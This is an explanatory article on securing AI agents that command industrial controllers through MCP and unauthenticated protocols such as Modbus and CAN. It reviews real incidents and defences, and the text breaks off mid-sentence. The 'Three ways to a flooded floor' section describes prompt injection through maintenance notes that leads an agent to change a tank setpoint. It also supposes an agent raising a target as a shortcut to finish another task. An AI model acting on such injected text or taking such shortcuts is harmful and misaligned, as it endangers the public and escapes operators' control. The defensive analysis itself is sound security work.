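# Securing AI agents that control physical equipment over protocols without authentication

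## How an agent's request becomes a machine's movement

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that run physical processes, from water treatment and power distribution to production lines and the inside of a car. Its central device is the controller, a small computer that reads sensors and drives actuators, which are parts such as valves, pumps, breakers and brakes that turn signals into physical action. In industry, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). Controllers exchange values and commands with other equipment in a fixed message format called a field protocol. Two of the most common field protocols, Modbus in industry and CAN in vehicles, have no authentication in their standard forms. Nothing in their messages proves who sent them, so a controller carries out any well-formed command that reaches it.

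Engineers are now connecting such equipment to AI agents. An agent is a language model that chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through software tools. Some tools only fetch readings, but others change what a machine does. These let an agent, which may misread its instructions or follow the wrong person's, send commands to equipment that cannot distinguish one sender from another.

For example, a small waterworks has a storage tank that customers draw water from all day. A sensor measures the water level, and a controller opens or closes an inlet valve to hold the level at a target called the setpoint, currently 70 percent. An operator types a request for an agent to lower the level to 60 percent before tomorrow's inspection.

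Engineers usually sort the equipment in such a plant by the Purdue model, which has levels from 0 to 5. The sensor and the valve are at level 0, and the controller is at level 1. Level 2 holds the operator's screens and the supervisory software for one process. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past readings, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Levels 0 to 3 typically have narrower predictive models, for jobs like spotting a failing pump. The tank request starts at level 4 or 5 and ends at level 0.

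### From a sentence to a valve

The operator's sentence goes to the program that runs the agent, which passes it to the language model with a list of tools and a description of each. If part of the text the model returns has the agreed structure, the program treats that part as a tool call, a request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In this case, the request is to set the tank's level target to 60. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The program calls the model with the tool list, executes any tool calls it returns, feeds the results back to it, and repeats until the model returns only plain text.

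At this point the program may well have identified the operator from his login, but the model receives only a single stream of text. That stream contains the operator's request, the tool descriptions and any logs, manuals or readings the agent has fetched. Markers show the source of each part, and the model is trained to respect them, but no mechanism enforces them. In a prompt injection attack, somebody exploits this gap by placing text in material the agent will read, so that the agent follows that person's instructions instead of the user's. CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI.

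The tool call then travels to a server, commonly in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call a server's tools. MCP is widely used in office software, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits. A call contains the tool's name and arguments. Since the July 2026 revision, every request also contains the protocol version and the client's "identity", which is only a software name and version number that the client fills in itself. Any proof of who is calling comes from a separate access token, which may be absent.

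The MCP server must map "this tank's level target" to a particular register (a numbered slot in the controller's memory) in a particular controller. It passes that address and the number 60 to a protocol client, the software that composes Modbus messages. The client opens a network connection to the controller and sends the request. A Modbus message has no fields for the operator, the agent or the token, so the only remaining trace of the request's origin is the network address of the machine running the client.

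The request goes to a Modbus server, which in Modbus terminology is the controller, while the device sending commands is the client. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) has the server check, in order, that it supports the requested function, that the register address is valid and that the value is valid. If all three checks pass, the server writes the value and returns an echo of the request as confirmation. None of these steps verifies the sender. The value check also does little when writing to a single register, because any number that fits in the register's sixteen bits is permitted. Whether 60 means percent, centimetres or nothing at all depends on how the vendor and the plant's programmer laid out the memory.

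The controller's target is now 60 percent instead of 70. A PLC runs one short program repeatedly, reading its inputs, computing, and writing its outputs. On its next pass, it reads a level of 70 percent, compares that with the target, and sends an electrical signal that closes the valve. These steps were never designed to check who changed the target, and they don't.

The agent works outside this fast loop. In Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, the controls engineer Tobey Strauch allows the hardware loop under 10 milliseconds and expects the MCP layer to add 10 to 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to steer a valve directly but fast enough to change a setpoint. Once the controller accepts a single message with a new setpoint, it applies that setpoint more than a hundred times a second until somebody writes another one. Strauch points out that a programmer can make the controller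 check values from the AI side before acting on them, but somebody has to write those checks for each plant.

### What the messages contain

The request that changes the tank's setpoint has seven fields. The first four form a header that Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) defines for Modbus/TCP, the version of Modbus for ordinary computer networks. The last three are the command itself.

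| Field in a Modbus/TCP write request | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | Lets the client match a reply to its request |
| Protocol identifier | Marks the message as Modbus |
| Length | Gives the number of bytes that follow |
| Unit identifier | Picks out one device when several sit behind a gateway |
| Function code | Gives the kind of action, here "write one register" |
| Register address | Gives the register to change |
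| Register value | Gives the new content |

None of the three fields with "identifier" in their names identifies the sender. The transaction identifier is a label that the client picks and the server copies back. The protocol identifier is the same in every Modbus message. The unit identifier refers to the receiver.

The guide does offer one form of access control, in which a device can keep a list of authorised network addresses and refuse connections from all others. Modbus-IDA left this to the implementer to add "if required". An address identifies only the computer, so if the operator's supervisory software and the agent's MCP server run on the same one, the controller gets the same address from both.

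Controller Area Network (CAN) does the corresponding job inside a car, where the engine, brakes and window motors each have their own control unit and all the units share a pair of wires. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) divides a data frame, the CAN term for a message, into seven fields as well.

| Field in a classic CAN data frame | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Start of frame | Marks the beginning and synchronises all units |
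| Arbitration field | Holds the identifier, which names the meaning of the data and sets the frame's priority, and a bit that separates data from requests for data |
| Control field | Gives the length of the data |
| Data field | Holds the content, at most eight bytes |
| CRC field | Holds a checksum |
| Acknowledgement field | Lets receivers confirm that the frame arrived undamaged |
| End of frame | Marks the end |

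The identifier in a CAN frame is a label for the data, such as "engine temperature", and names neither the unit that sent the frame nor the one that should act on it. Every unit receives every frame and uses the label to determine whether it needs the data. Any unit may start to transmit when the wires are idle. *Controller Area Network classic (CAN CC)*, from the protocol's users' association, CAN in Automation, advises that each identifier should be unique in the network, so in a well-designed car only one unit sends "engine temperature". Receivers cannot check that designers have followed this convention. All receivers acknowledge a frame by overwriting the same single bit, so the sender can tell only that at least one unit received it, not which one.

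Both protocols guard their messages against damage. The sender computes a checksum from the message using a published formula, the receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch means that something changed in transit. CAN combines its checksum, a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), with several other tests. Bosch put the probability of an undetected corrupted frame at less than the message error rate times 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. If interference damaged one frame in a thousand, fewer than one frame in twenty trillion would arrive damaged and undetected. Modbus/TCP relies on the checksum of the underlying network, and Modbus-IDA called the chance of undetected corruption there "infinitesimal".

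These figures apply to accidental errors. The checksum formula contains no secret, so a device that sends a false command can attach a correct checksum, and the receiver finds nothing wrong. Detecting forgery would require the sender to compute the check with a key that outsiders lack. Older documents can mislead a modern reader because they use "security" to mean reliability. Bosch, for example, promises control "with a very high level of security" at the start of its document, then discusses noise, broken units and retransmission.

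### Why nobody asked for the sender's name

Leaving out authentication was reasonable when Modbus was designed. Modicon published the protocol in 1979, primarily for use with its own programmable logic controllers (PLCs), according to Control Global's *Introduction to Modbus*. Messages ran over a dedicated serial cable or a closed network, and the SANS Internet Storm Center notes that the protocol was never meant for open networks. Anyone who could send a message on that cable was already in the plant and could turn the valve by hand, so authentication would have added little protection. The designers guarded against the main danger, which was electrical noise that changed one number into another.

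The same goes for CAN. Uwe Kiencke began the work at Bosch in 1983 because no existing network met the needs of car engineers, according to CAN in Automation's *History of CAN technology*. In *Automotive Serial Controller Area Network*, Kiencke, Dais and Litschel (1986) described the result as a link between control units within a car and promised safe operation "in noisy automotive environments". The network fitted under the bonnet and behind the dashboard. Naming frames by content instead of by sender was also convenient, because a manufacturer could add a unit that only listened without changing the others.

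In 1999, Modbus moved onto TCP/IP, the protocol family of the internet, but its messages stayed the same. Anyone who could reach a device's address could now send it commands, where previously they had to be on the same cable. Authenticated versions of the industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, but many plants still run the old ones, as CISA wrote in February 2026 guidance quoted by MeriTalk.

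### How people build the link today

Connecting an agent to a Modbus controller takes very little work. *Modbus MCP Server* is a free Python package that reached version 0.4.0 in September 2026. Its stated purpose is to let language-model agents monitor sensors and operate devices in buildings and industry. It gives agents one tool for reading registers and another for writing them. The owner can give devices plain names, such as "boiler" or "valve", which people can then use in ordinary sentences. By default, the server accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, which blocks other machines on the network but not other programs on that computer. Authentication is off unless the owner turns it on.

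Research prototypes go further. Köhle and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, built a simulated factory in which modules around a hexagonal conveyor put wooden blocks on plates, inspect them, and recycle or deliver them. Each module has its own MCP server, which wraps the module's functions as agent tools. The field protocol is OPC UA, a newer industrial standard that, unlike Modbus, has optional authentication of its own. The agent gets only each tool's name, description and expected arguments; the MCP server alone holds the module's address and the details of the call. (The prototype also hides tools that make no physical sense at the moment, such as inspecting a plate that has not arrived.)

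The reason to use an agent is to handle faults that nobody listed in advance, since a conventional scheduler needs a programmed response for each fault. The researchers were interested in "silent" faults, in which a module reports success but nothing has moved. An agent can notice that the state of the factory contradicts the report. They tested three arrangements of agents on nine production tasks, running each task ten times. A single agent with all the tools and a group of agents that messaged one another directly each solved 93 percent on average. The third arrangement, in which one agent coordinated the others, was the only one to work around a silent conveyor fault in all ten runs, which it did by sending plates the other way.

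This was a simulation, and the model, Gemma 4 31B, was a modest one for late 2026. But the simulated modules have the same kind of interface as real ones, and physical hardware could replace them, according to the paper. The success rate was 93 percent. The other 7 percent affected only simulated wooden blocks, but the same failure rate would matter more if the agent were controlling a real tank.

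MCP itself does not require the people who build such links to control access, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. Servers that support authorisation and that clients reach over HTTP "should" follow its rules, which in the language of standards is a strong recommendation. Servers that run as a local process and exchange text directly with the agent "should not" follow them, and instead take their credentials from their environment.

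Where the rules apply, the client must attach an access token to every request. The server must validate the token, confirm that it was issued for that server, and not accept or pass on any other token. Tokens come with scopes, which are named permissions, so a waterworks could issue its agent a token that only allows it to read the tank level. If the agent then tried to write a value, the server would refuse and name the missing permission. An agent acting for a user should respond by requesting a token with broader permissions.

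Authentication proves who sent a message, and authorisation determines what that sender may do. The MCP document deals mostly with authentication, despite its title. *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), from WorkOS, which sells such login services, lists what the specification leaves to the implementer, including which tools the holder of a valid token may call and who gives consent when an agent runs on a schedule with no person present. In the tank example, a token with write permission does not establish whether a target of 60 percent or 5 percent is sensible.

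The token also goes no further than the MCP server, and the controller would carry out the same write from any other program that reached it. Strauch is reassured that an AI application can reach the machine only through the MCP layer. This is true of the agent in his design, but the controller cannot enforce that route for other programs.

### Three ways to a flooded floor

Suppose the tank overflows because somebody or something set its target far too high. This could have happened in three different ways.

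An outsider may have reached the plant's network and sent a well-formed write request directly to the controller, which treated it like any other. In that case, the agent played no part, and the waterworks would have been just as exposed without one.

An outsider could also have misled the agent without touching the plant's network. The outsider would have put text into something the agent reads, such as a maintenance note or a supplier's document, and the agent would then have made the change itself, through the proper server and with a valid token. Every identity check would have correctly identified the sender as the waterworks' own agent.

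The agent may also have caused the harm itself, without any outsider involved. It might have read a value in centimetres as a percentage, relied on a stuck sensor, or raised the target because that was the quickest way to finish some other task. In that case, the operator and the agent were both who they claimed to be, and nobody had tampered with anything the agent read.

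## What happened when controllers that trust every sender could be reached

An outsider commanding a controller directly, with no agent involved, is the oldest of these dangers and the one with a long public record. Some engineers would put the protection against it in the protocol, others on the network path, in a program that checks commands, or in a separate safety system, and some would keep language models out of active control. They all argue from much the same incidents but disagree about which fault caused the damage.

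### From Maroochy to Kyiv

In 2000, a man used a laptop and a radio to command sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. He had helped install the stations as a contractor's employee, and the council had turned him down for a job. The stations could not distinguish his radio messages from the council's. Around 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, creeks and the grounds of a hotel. Staff spent weeks treating the problem as faulty equipment, and the attacks ended only when police stopped his car and found the laptop and radio inside.

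In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that the damage could go beyond a spill or an outage when they wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator using only remote commands, in a test called Aurora. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside estimates put the number of damaged centrifuges at about a thousand. The malware reached Natanz even though the plant had no internet connection, probably because somebody carried it in on a removable drive.

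In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for up to six hours. Crews restored it by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attackers had worked through the companies' control systems, so their commands would have passed a check of the sender's identity at the substations. A year later, malware that could generate messages in the grid's field protocols opened breakers at a substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power for an hour.

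### No heat in Lviv

FrostyGoop is a small Windows program that sends Modbus commands. Dragos, an industrial security company, found it in April 2024. In *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, Dragos analysts Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) linked it to a January 2024 attack on a company in Lviv, Ukraine, that heats over 600 apartment buildings. Their account relies on details from Ukraine's security service. The intruders entered the company's network through an internet-facing router, possibly in April 2023. Little separated that router from the management servers and heating controllers, so the intruders could send Modbus commands to the controllers from their own machines. The controllers then reported false measurements, the heating system ran incorrectly, and residents lost heating in sub-zero weather. Repairs took almost two days.

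Parts of this account are disputed. Trout Software's *FrostyGoop Malware Report* collects objections from members of SCADASEC, a mailing list for control-system security. Citing official Ukrainian sources, they said the attack damaged 324 heating units, with half the heat restored in 6 hours and all of it in 13. They also argued that the devices Dragos named are mostly used to read heat meters, and that the only link between those devices and the malware was the address of one in Romania. According to The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, Ukraine's security service counted "more than 600 households" rather than 600 buildings and said the damage was repaired quickly.

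The size of the outage is therefore uncertain, and so is FrostyGoop's role, which Dragos inferred rather than observed. The claim that somebody sent Modbus commands to the controllers has better support because it comes from the Ukrainian forensic examination, although the objectors doubt that these devices control heat at all. Trout Software also considers FrostyGoop too crude to be a state's weapon, calling it "a generic Modbus client with limited functionality". But a generic client is enough to command a Modbus controller, and the free package that connects agents to boilers includes one.

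The training institute SANS concluded that "Access is the Vulnerability". Dragos advised owners to keep Modbus devices off the internet, divide their networks and watch Modbus traffic for unusual commands.

### A dam, thirty farms and a heat plant

On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a gate at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway. According to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025), 500 litres a second ran out for four hours before anyone noticed, which comes to about 7,200 cubic metres. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) reports that the valve's web control page had a weak password and that the river below was large enough to carry the extra water. The dam therefore had some authentication, which the hackers passed by entering the correct password.

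A much larger attack hit Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from the national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes how attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. At each farm, the attackers could reach the substation that connects it to the grid. The firewall there had a remote-access page on the internet that required a password but no second factor. Behind the firewall, many devices still had their factory passwords. The attackers disabled the controllers that the grid operator uses to monitor and command the farm.

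The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, and that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. At the large heat plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-destroying program.

Two details from the farms bear on what protection would have been worth. Some of the computers that display the substation's state had a password other than the installer's default. The attackers tried to break into those, failed, and left them undamaged. Some of the controllers could also verify a digital signature on new firmware, which amounts to authentication for software. The manufacturer had left that feature for owners to turn on, and at the affected farms nobody had. (A flaw in it, since fixed, could have let attackers bypass it anyway.)

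CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published only in August 2026, disclosed another attack from the same day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The plant's controllers were not on the internet, but one device there had a modem on a private cellular network that a grid operator used to communicate with sites like the wind farms. Any device on that network could contact any other. The attackers entered the network from a wind farm and reached the plant through the device with the modem, which still had its default password. They explored for days, then stopped the Siemens controllers that ran a steam turbine and the water treatment system, and set passwords on them to keep the staff from restarting them.

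The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. Customers never lost heat. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, and the plant at first blamed engineers who were doing maintenance that day. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks. Like the weeks of supposed equipment faults at Maroochy, this suggests that some incidents are missing from the public record because they were mistaken for breakdowns.

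The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that a senior minister said the attacks disclosed in January came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings on the wind and solar farms don't support a claim that severe. In July 2026 the coordinated attacks were formally blamed on Russia's Federal Security Service, but CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone.

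### American controllers in 2026

Attackers in the United States seldom needed such a detour. FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published on 7 April, describes one campaign. Since at least March, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, at local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The early warnings concerned Rockwell Automation equipment, and an update on 22 July added Schneider Electric and Siemens.

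The group changed or deleted controllers' programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. In a few cases this caused operational disruption and financial loss. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the altered program kept the ordinary control logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Those limits were in the same controller. Plants with dangerous processes usually also have a safety system on separate equipment, but attackers reached one of those in the 2017 TRITON incident.

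The agencies wrote that they were "not highlighting a new vulnerability" and called the targeting opportunistic. They told owners to take controllers off the internet and, where a controller has a physical mode switch, to leave it in the "run" position, which blocks remote changes to the program. The switch position would not protect the waterworks tank from a bad setpoint, because operators need to change setpoints while the program runs. The agencies put ultimate responsibility on manufacturers, who they said should make products secure by default and stop charging extra for basic security features.

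In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard targeted controllers made by Unitronics, compromising at least 75 devices and replacing their programs. Investigators were still finding the malicious code in 2026.

A more widespread disruption began on 27 July 2026. By 30 July, water utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers changed the network addresses of two older models of Rockwell controller and set passwords on them, which cut operators off from their own equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. Lyngaas reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) that low pressure can let untreated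 groundwater seep into the pipes, and that some utilities told customers to boil their water. Cybersecurity Dive later put the number of states at 12 and reported that some operators had briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods.

The harm varied a good deal between utilities. The FBI and EPA attributed the differences to the controller's model, its job (including whether it ran equipment or only monitored it), and whether staff could switch to manual operation. They also suspected that outside contractors had made things worse by giving many customers the same vulnerable setup.

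CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Not all of these systems were disrupted. Most of the targets were controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, and many had no firewall or gateway in between, as Paganini noted in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026). In an alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) warned that even well-run utilities could be exposed without knowing it, because operators, vendors or installers may have added modems that nobody recorded.

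In July, both the seven agencies and the FBI and EPA suggested using private cellular networks to isolate equipment. Within weeks, CERT Polska published its account of an attack through such a network. It recommended blocking traffic between devices on these networks and treating the networks as untrusted. A plant that cannot check its network's settings should trust the network no more than the internet. The American suggestion is sound only if someone has configured the network to block traffic between devices, and CERT Polska's surveys found that many Polish networks let devices communicate freely.

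### What the August advisory reports about AI

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It reports that attackers were "conducting reconnaissance and capability development" against Siemens controllers in the United States, using "AI-generated exploitation scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools". The targeted controllers were exposed to the internet and ran outdated software or had weak protection, including some with default or barely configured authentication.

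The agencies reported that the attackers used the scripts to read and write data in controllers' memory, perhaps to test their abilities or to prepare for later disruption. The agencies judged that the attackers probably intended to prepare for "operational effects", but reported no stopped processes or broken equipment. In their account, people used AI to write attack software faster and with less expertise. The agencies did not describe an AI agent choosing and sending commands by itself.

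Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed any destructive use of these scripts since then. *Siemens S7 PLC Advisory AA26-231A*, a 22 October post by the security firm Ampyx Cyber, still describes the activity as probing. Attackers had stopped Siemens controllers of the same series at the smaller Polish heat plant eight months before the advisory, but CERT Polska reported no use of AI there. The advisory is evidence that AI is helping attackers prepare, but not that AI has caused physical damage.

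### How many controllers are within reach

Dragos counted over 46,000 industrial devices worldwide that communicated over Modbus and were exposed to the internet. The figure is from July 2024, so it is only a rough guide to the current scale. It covers only Modbus and doesn't distinguish devices that run boilers from those that read meters.

An internet scan also misses some of the relevant equipment, because it can count only the controllers that a stranger can reach directly, not those reachable through another compromised device. CERT Polska found that the device that let attackers into the smaller heat plant had not been visible on the public internet. According to Dragos, the Lviv controllers became reachable once someone was inside the company's network.

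### Which fault did the damage

The recent incidents combined several weaknesses, and missing authentication in the field protocol was only one of them.

| Incident | How attackers reached the equipment | Passwords and settings | Role of missing authentication in the field protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lviv, 2024 | Through a router, then a poorly divided network | Attackers also stole user credentials | Probably direct, if Dragos's account is right |
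| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Control page on the web | Weak password | None apparent |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote-access page on the internet | Default passwords, no second factor, signature check off | Little or none |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Private cellular network open between devices | Default password on the device with the modem | Possible at the last step |
| Rockwell and other controllers, 2026 | Directly over the internet | Poor configuration | Unclear, since attackers mainly changed programs |
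| US water utilities, July 2026 | Directly over the internet, often by cellular modem | Attackers turned on passwords that owners had not set | Unclear, since attackers mainly changed settings |

In every incident in the table, attackers had a network path to the equipment. This is the best evidence for putting the protection on that path, because closing it would have stopped each attack whatever the protocol. Closing it would also have been cheap in many cases, and a water utility can put a gateway in front of a modem much sooner than it can replace its controllers.

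But owners keep leaving paths open, often without knowing it. The Polish heat plant had no controllers on the internet, and its firewall withstood the attackers' login attempts, but they got in through a modem installed for the grid operator. People who want authentication in every message can fairly reply that intruders will always find some path, and that a controller that obeys any sender then gives them full control immediately.

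The passwords complicate that reply. The equipment at the dam and the Polish farms required a login, which the attackers had or guessed. The controllers at the water utilities had a password feature, but no one used it until the attackers did. Cryptographic keys are much harder to guess than passwords, but somebody still has to issue them, store them and replace them when a contractor leaves. An owner who never changed a default password may not manage keys well either. The signature check in Poland also went unused, which suggests that authentication will often stay off if an owner has to remember to turn it on.

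The role of outdated software is less clear. The August advisory lists it among the weaknesses attackers were looking for. Some of the firewalls at the Polish farms had gone unpatched for long periods, but CERT Polska could not establish that the attackers had used the unpatched flaws. The flaw in the Lviv router remains unidentified.

Once attackers had access, the damage depended mostly on things outside the protocol. The river in Norway had room for the water, the Polish farms could generate power without a link to the grid operator, and the heat plant had backups. Some American utilities had staff who could run the pumps by hand.

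## The case for authenticating every command

A firewall in front of a water utility's modem keeps strangers out, but the controller behind it still accepts commands from anyone who gets past. Standards bodies, CISA and other advocates of secure-by-design products want the controller itself to check who sent a command before carrying it out. Their strongest argument is that every other defence is a substitute for this check. A firewall filters traffic by the sender's network address, and monitoring software looks for patterns in the traffic, but neither verifies who sent a command. Every command must reach the controller, so a check there works even when the command comes through a modem the owner has forgotten about.

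CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buyer's guide written with 11 partner bodies, advises against products that rely entirely on keeping attackers out of the OT network. The agencies value segmentation, which divides a network into zones, but they had "consistently observed accidental breaks" in it. They also doubt that add-on security products can reliably recognise illegitimate commands. Such products often have to model the whole plant from outside, whereas a controller is already part of the process.

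*DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011), the security specification for a field protocol that most of the world's power grids use, warns of "rogue applications" on the same computer as the legitimate one. A check on each message can guard against these if the rogue application can't get the key, but protecting the connection between two machines can't. The waterworks has this problem if the operator's supervisory software and the agent's MCP server share a computer.

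### How a controller can check a command

Suppose the waterworks buys a controller that can authenticate commands. In the simplest arrangement, an engineer loads the same secret key, a long random number, into the controller and the MCP server. Before the server sends the request to set the tank's target to 60, it runs the request and the key through a published formula and attaches the result, a short number called a message authentication code. The controller runs the request it received and its own copy of the key through the same formula. If the two results match, the sender had the key and nobody altered the request on the way.

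The usual formula is HMAC, which Rockwell Automation's *Secure Authentication* lists as the basis of an option that owners can switch on in its DNP3 settings. It uses a hash function H, which turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length and which nobody can feasibly run backwards:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here K is the key, padded to a fixed length, m is the message, and a and b are published constants. ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Everything in the formula except K is public or travels with the message. The checksums in CAN and Modbus have no such key. A random guess at a 128-bit code has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, of being right.

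An outsider who recorded a valid command to fill the tank last Tuesday could send it again today, and its code would still match. To prevent such a replay, the sender can include a counter in the message before computing the code, and the controller then rejects any number it has already received. A timestamp also works if the clocks are synchronized, but those on old devices may not be. In DNP3 Secure Authentication, the controller instead answers an important command with a new random number, and the sender must return a code computed over that number and the command. A recorded exchange can't be reused because its code was computed over a different number.

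Shared keys become awkward as a plant grows. If five programs send commands to 40 controllers and every pair has its own key, there are 200 keys to manage. If they all share one key, the controllers can't distinguish the programs. Certificates reduce the work. Each program and controller has a private key that it never reveals and a matching public key that anyone may know. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority the plant trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular program or controller. The same plant needs 45 certificates, one for each program and each controller.

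To open a connection, each side presents its certificate and proves that it has the private key. The two sides then usually agree on a temporary shared key for the messages that follow, because shared-key arithmetic is much faster than public-key arithmetic. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) describes it as common to establish trust with public keys and protect most of the traffic with shared keys.

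Once the controller has established who sent a command, it must look up what that sender may do, usually by a role such as "viewer" or "operator". In the secure version of Modbus, the certificate itself contains the role, as INCIBE's *Evolving towards secure Modbus* explains, so a client can't give itself a higher role without a new certificate from the certificate authority. The controller checks the role against its own rules and rejects a write from a client that may only read.

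### Five protocols with a check available

Standards bodies have already added such checks to the main industrial protocols. The Modbus/TCP Security specification (Modbus Organization, 2021) keeps the old message unchanged and sends it inside TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. SunSpec, a standards group for solar equipment, has a similar version with certificates and roles. CIP Security protects the Common Industrial Protocol, which is widely used in factories, and BACnet/SC does the same for BACnet, a protocol for heating, ventilation and other building equipment. OPC UA, the newer standard used in the simulated factory with the wooden blocks, had security from the start.

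| Protocol | What it can prove | What it leaves open | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus/TCP Security | Which client sent the command, that nobody altered it, and the client's role | How narrowly the controller's rules limit each role; Modbus over serial cable | Controllers that can run TLS, and an authority to issue certificates |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | That the control station holds the key and sent this command now | The person or program behind the station; message contents stay readable | Devices that support it, though older ones can stay on the same network, and a way to distribute keys |
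| CIP Security | Which device sent the command, and that nobody altered it | Often the person or program using that device | Newer devices, and software to load certificates or shared keys |
| OPC UA | Which application sent the command and, if the owner wishes, which user | Whether the owner turns security on and keeps the list of trusted certificates correct | Clients and servers that implement the security features fully |
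| BACnet/SC | That a device belongs to the building's network | What each member of the network may command | Devices or routers that support it, a central hub, and an authority to issue certificates |

The protocols also differ in how precisely they can limit what a sender does. According to *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), an OPC UA server can apply different access rules to each data point depending on the user. A waterworks could therefore let an agent change only the tank's target.

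OPC UA also shows that a sound standard doesn't guarantee secure equipment. Germany's information security office analysed the standard and found no systematic errors. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (Erba, Müller and Tippenhauer, 2021) later examined 48 products and software libraries and found security problems in 38. Seven did not support the security features at all. The other 31 supported them partly, relied on incomplete libraries and had misleading instructions. In laboratory tests of the libraries, some programs accepted certificates they had not been configured to trust, so they set up an encrypted connection with an impostor.

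Erba and colleagues also cite a scan that found security configuration problems in 92 percent of the OPC UA servers it examined on the internet. These figures are at least five years old, and the OPC Foundation has since improved the specification in response to the paper. But OPC UA's designers considered security from the beginning. Adding security to Modbus, which has over four decades of existing equipment, is unlikely to go more smoothly.

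### Why Johnny can't authenticate

CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate* on 10 February 2026 to explain why so few plants use the secure versions of these protocols. The agency worked with equipment makers and standards organisations, and interviewed owners and operators in the water and wastewater, transportation, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture sectors. According to *CISA Offers Guidance on Risks from Legacy Protocols*, the interviews were meant to find out what motivates owners to secure their communications and what stops them.

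According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators wanted authentication but objected to the price. They particularly wanted message signing, because it stops forged commands. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component itself did, and some makers charge a licence fee on top. Owners then have to train staff and set up a way to manage certificates. Many found the costs of network segmentation and monitoring easier to predict and justify.

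They also feared outages. Some worried that encryption would hide traffic from their fault-finding tools, and others that the extra computation would delay urgent messages. The standard for electrical substations, IEC 61850, allows certain protection messages at most 3 milliseconds end to end, and a slow device might exceed that if it had to compute an authentication code for each one. These are operators' concerns rather than measured effects, and CISA asked manufacturers to publish performance tests to settle the matter. For commands from an agent, the delay hardly matters, because the MCP layer is already slower than that and the tank's target changes perhaps once a day.

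Certificates were the hardest part. Most of the operators found them difficult to deploy and maintain and needed a contractor's help. Operators also worried that a controller would discard a critical safety message because somebody had forgotten to renew an expiring certificate. It was often unclear who was responsible for renewals, since operations staff look after the field devices and security staff look after the certificates. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, had a similar problem in 2014 when it demonstrated DNP3 Secure Authentication with equipment from several vendors. The demonstration combined secure and insecure devices, but managing the keys was "a particular challenge".

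Part of the trouble is a misunderstanding that CISA tries to clear up. Many operators assumed that secure communication means encrypting everything. Signing, in CISA's terms, proves where a message came from and that nobody changed it, while encryption hides its contents. A plant can sign its commands and leave them readable, so that monitoring tools continue to work. The agency advises owners to:

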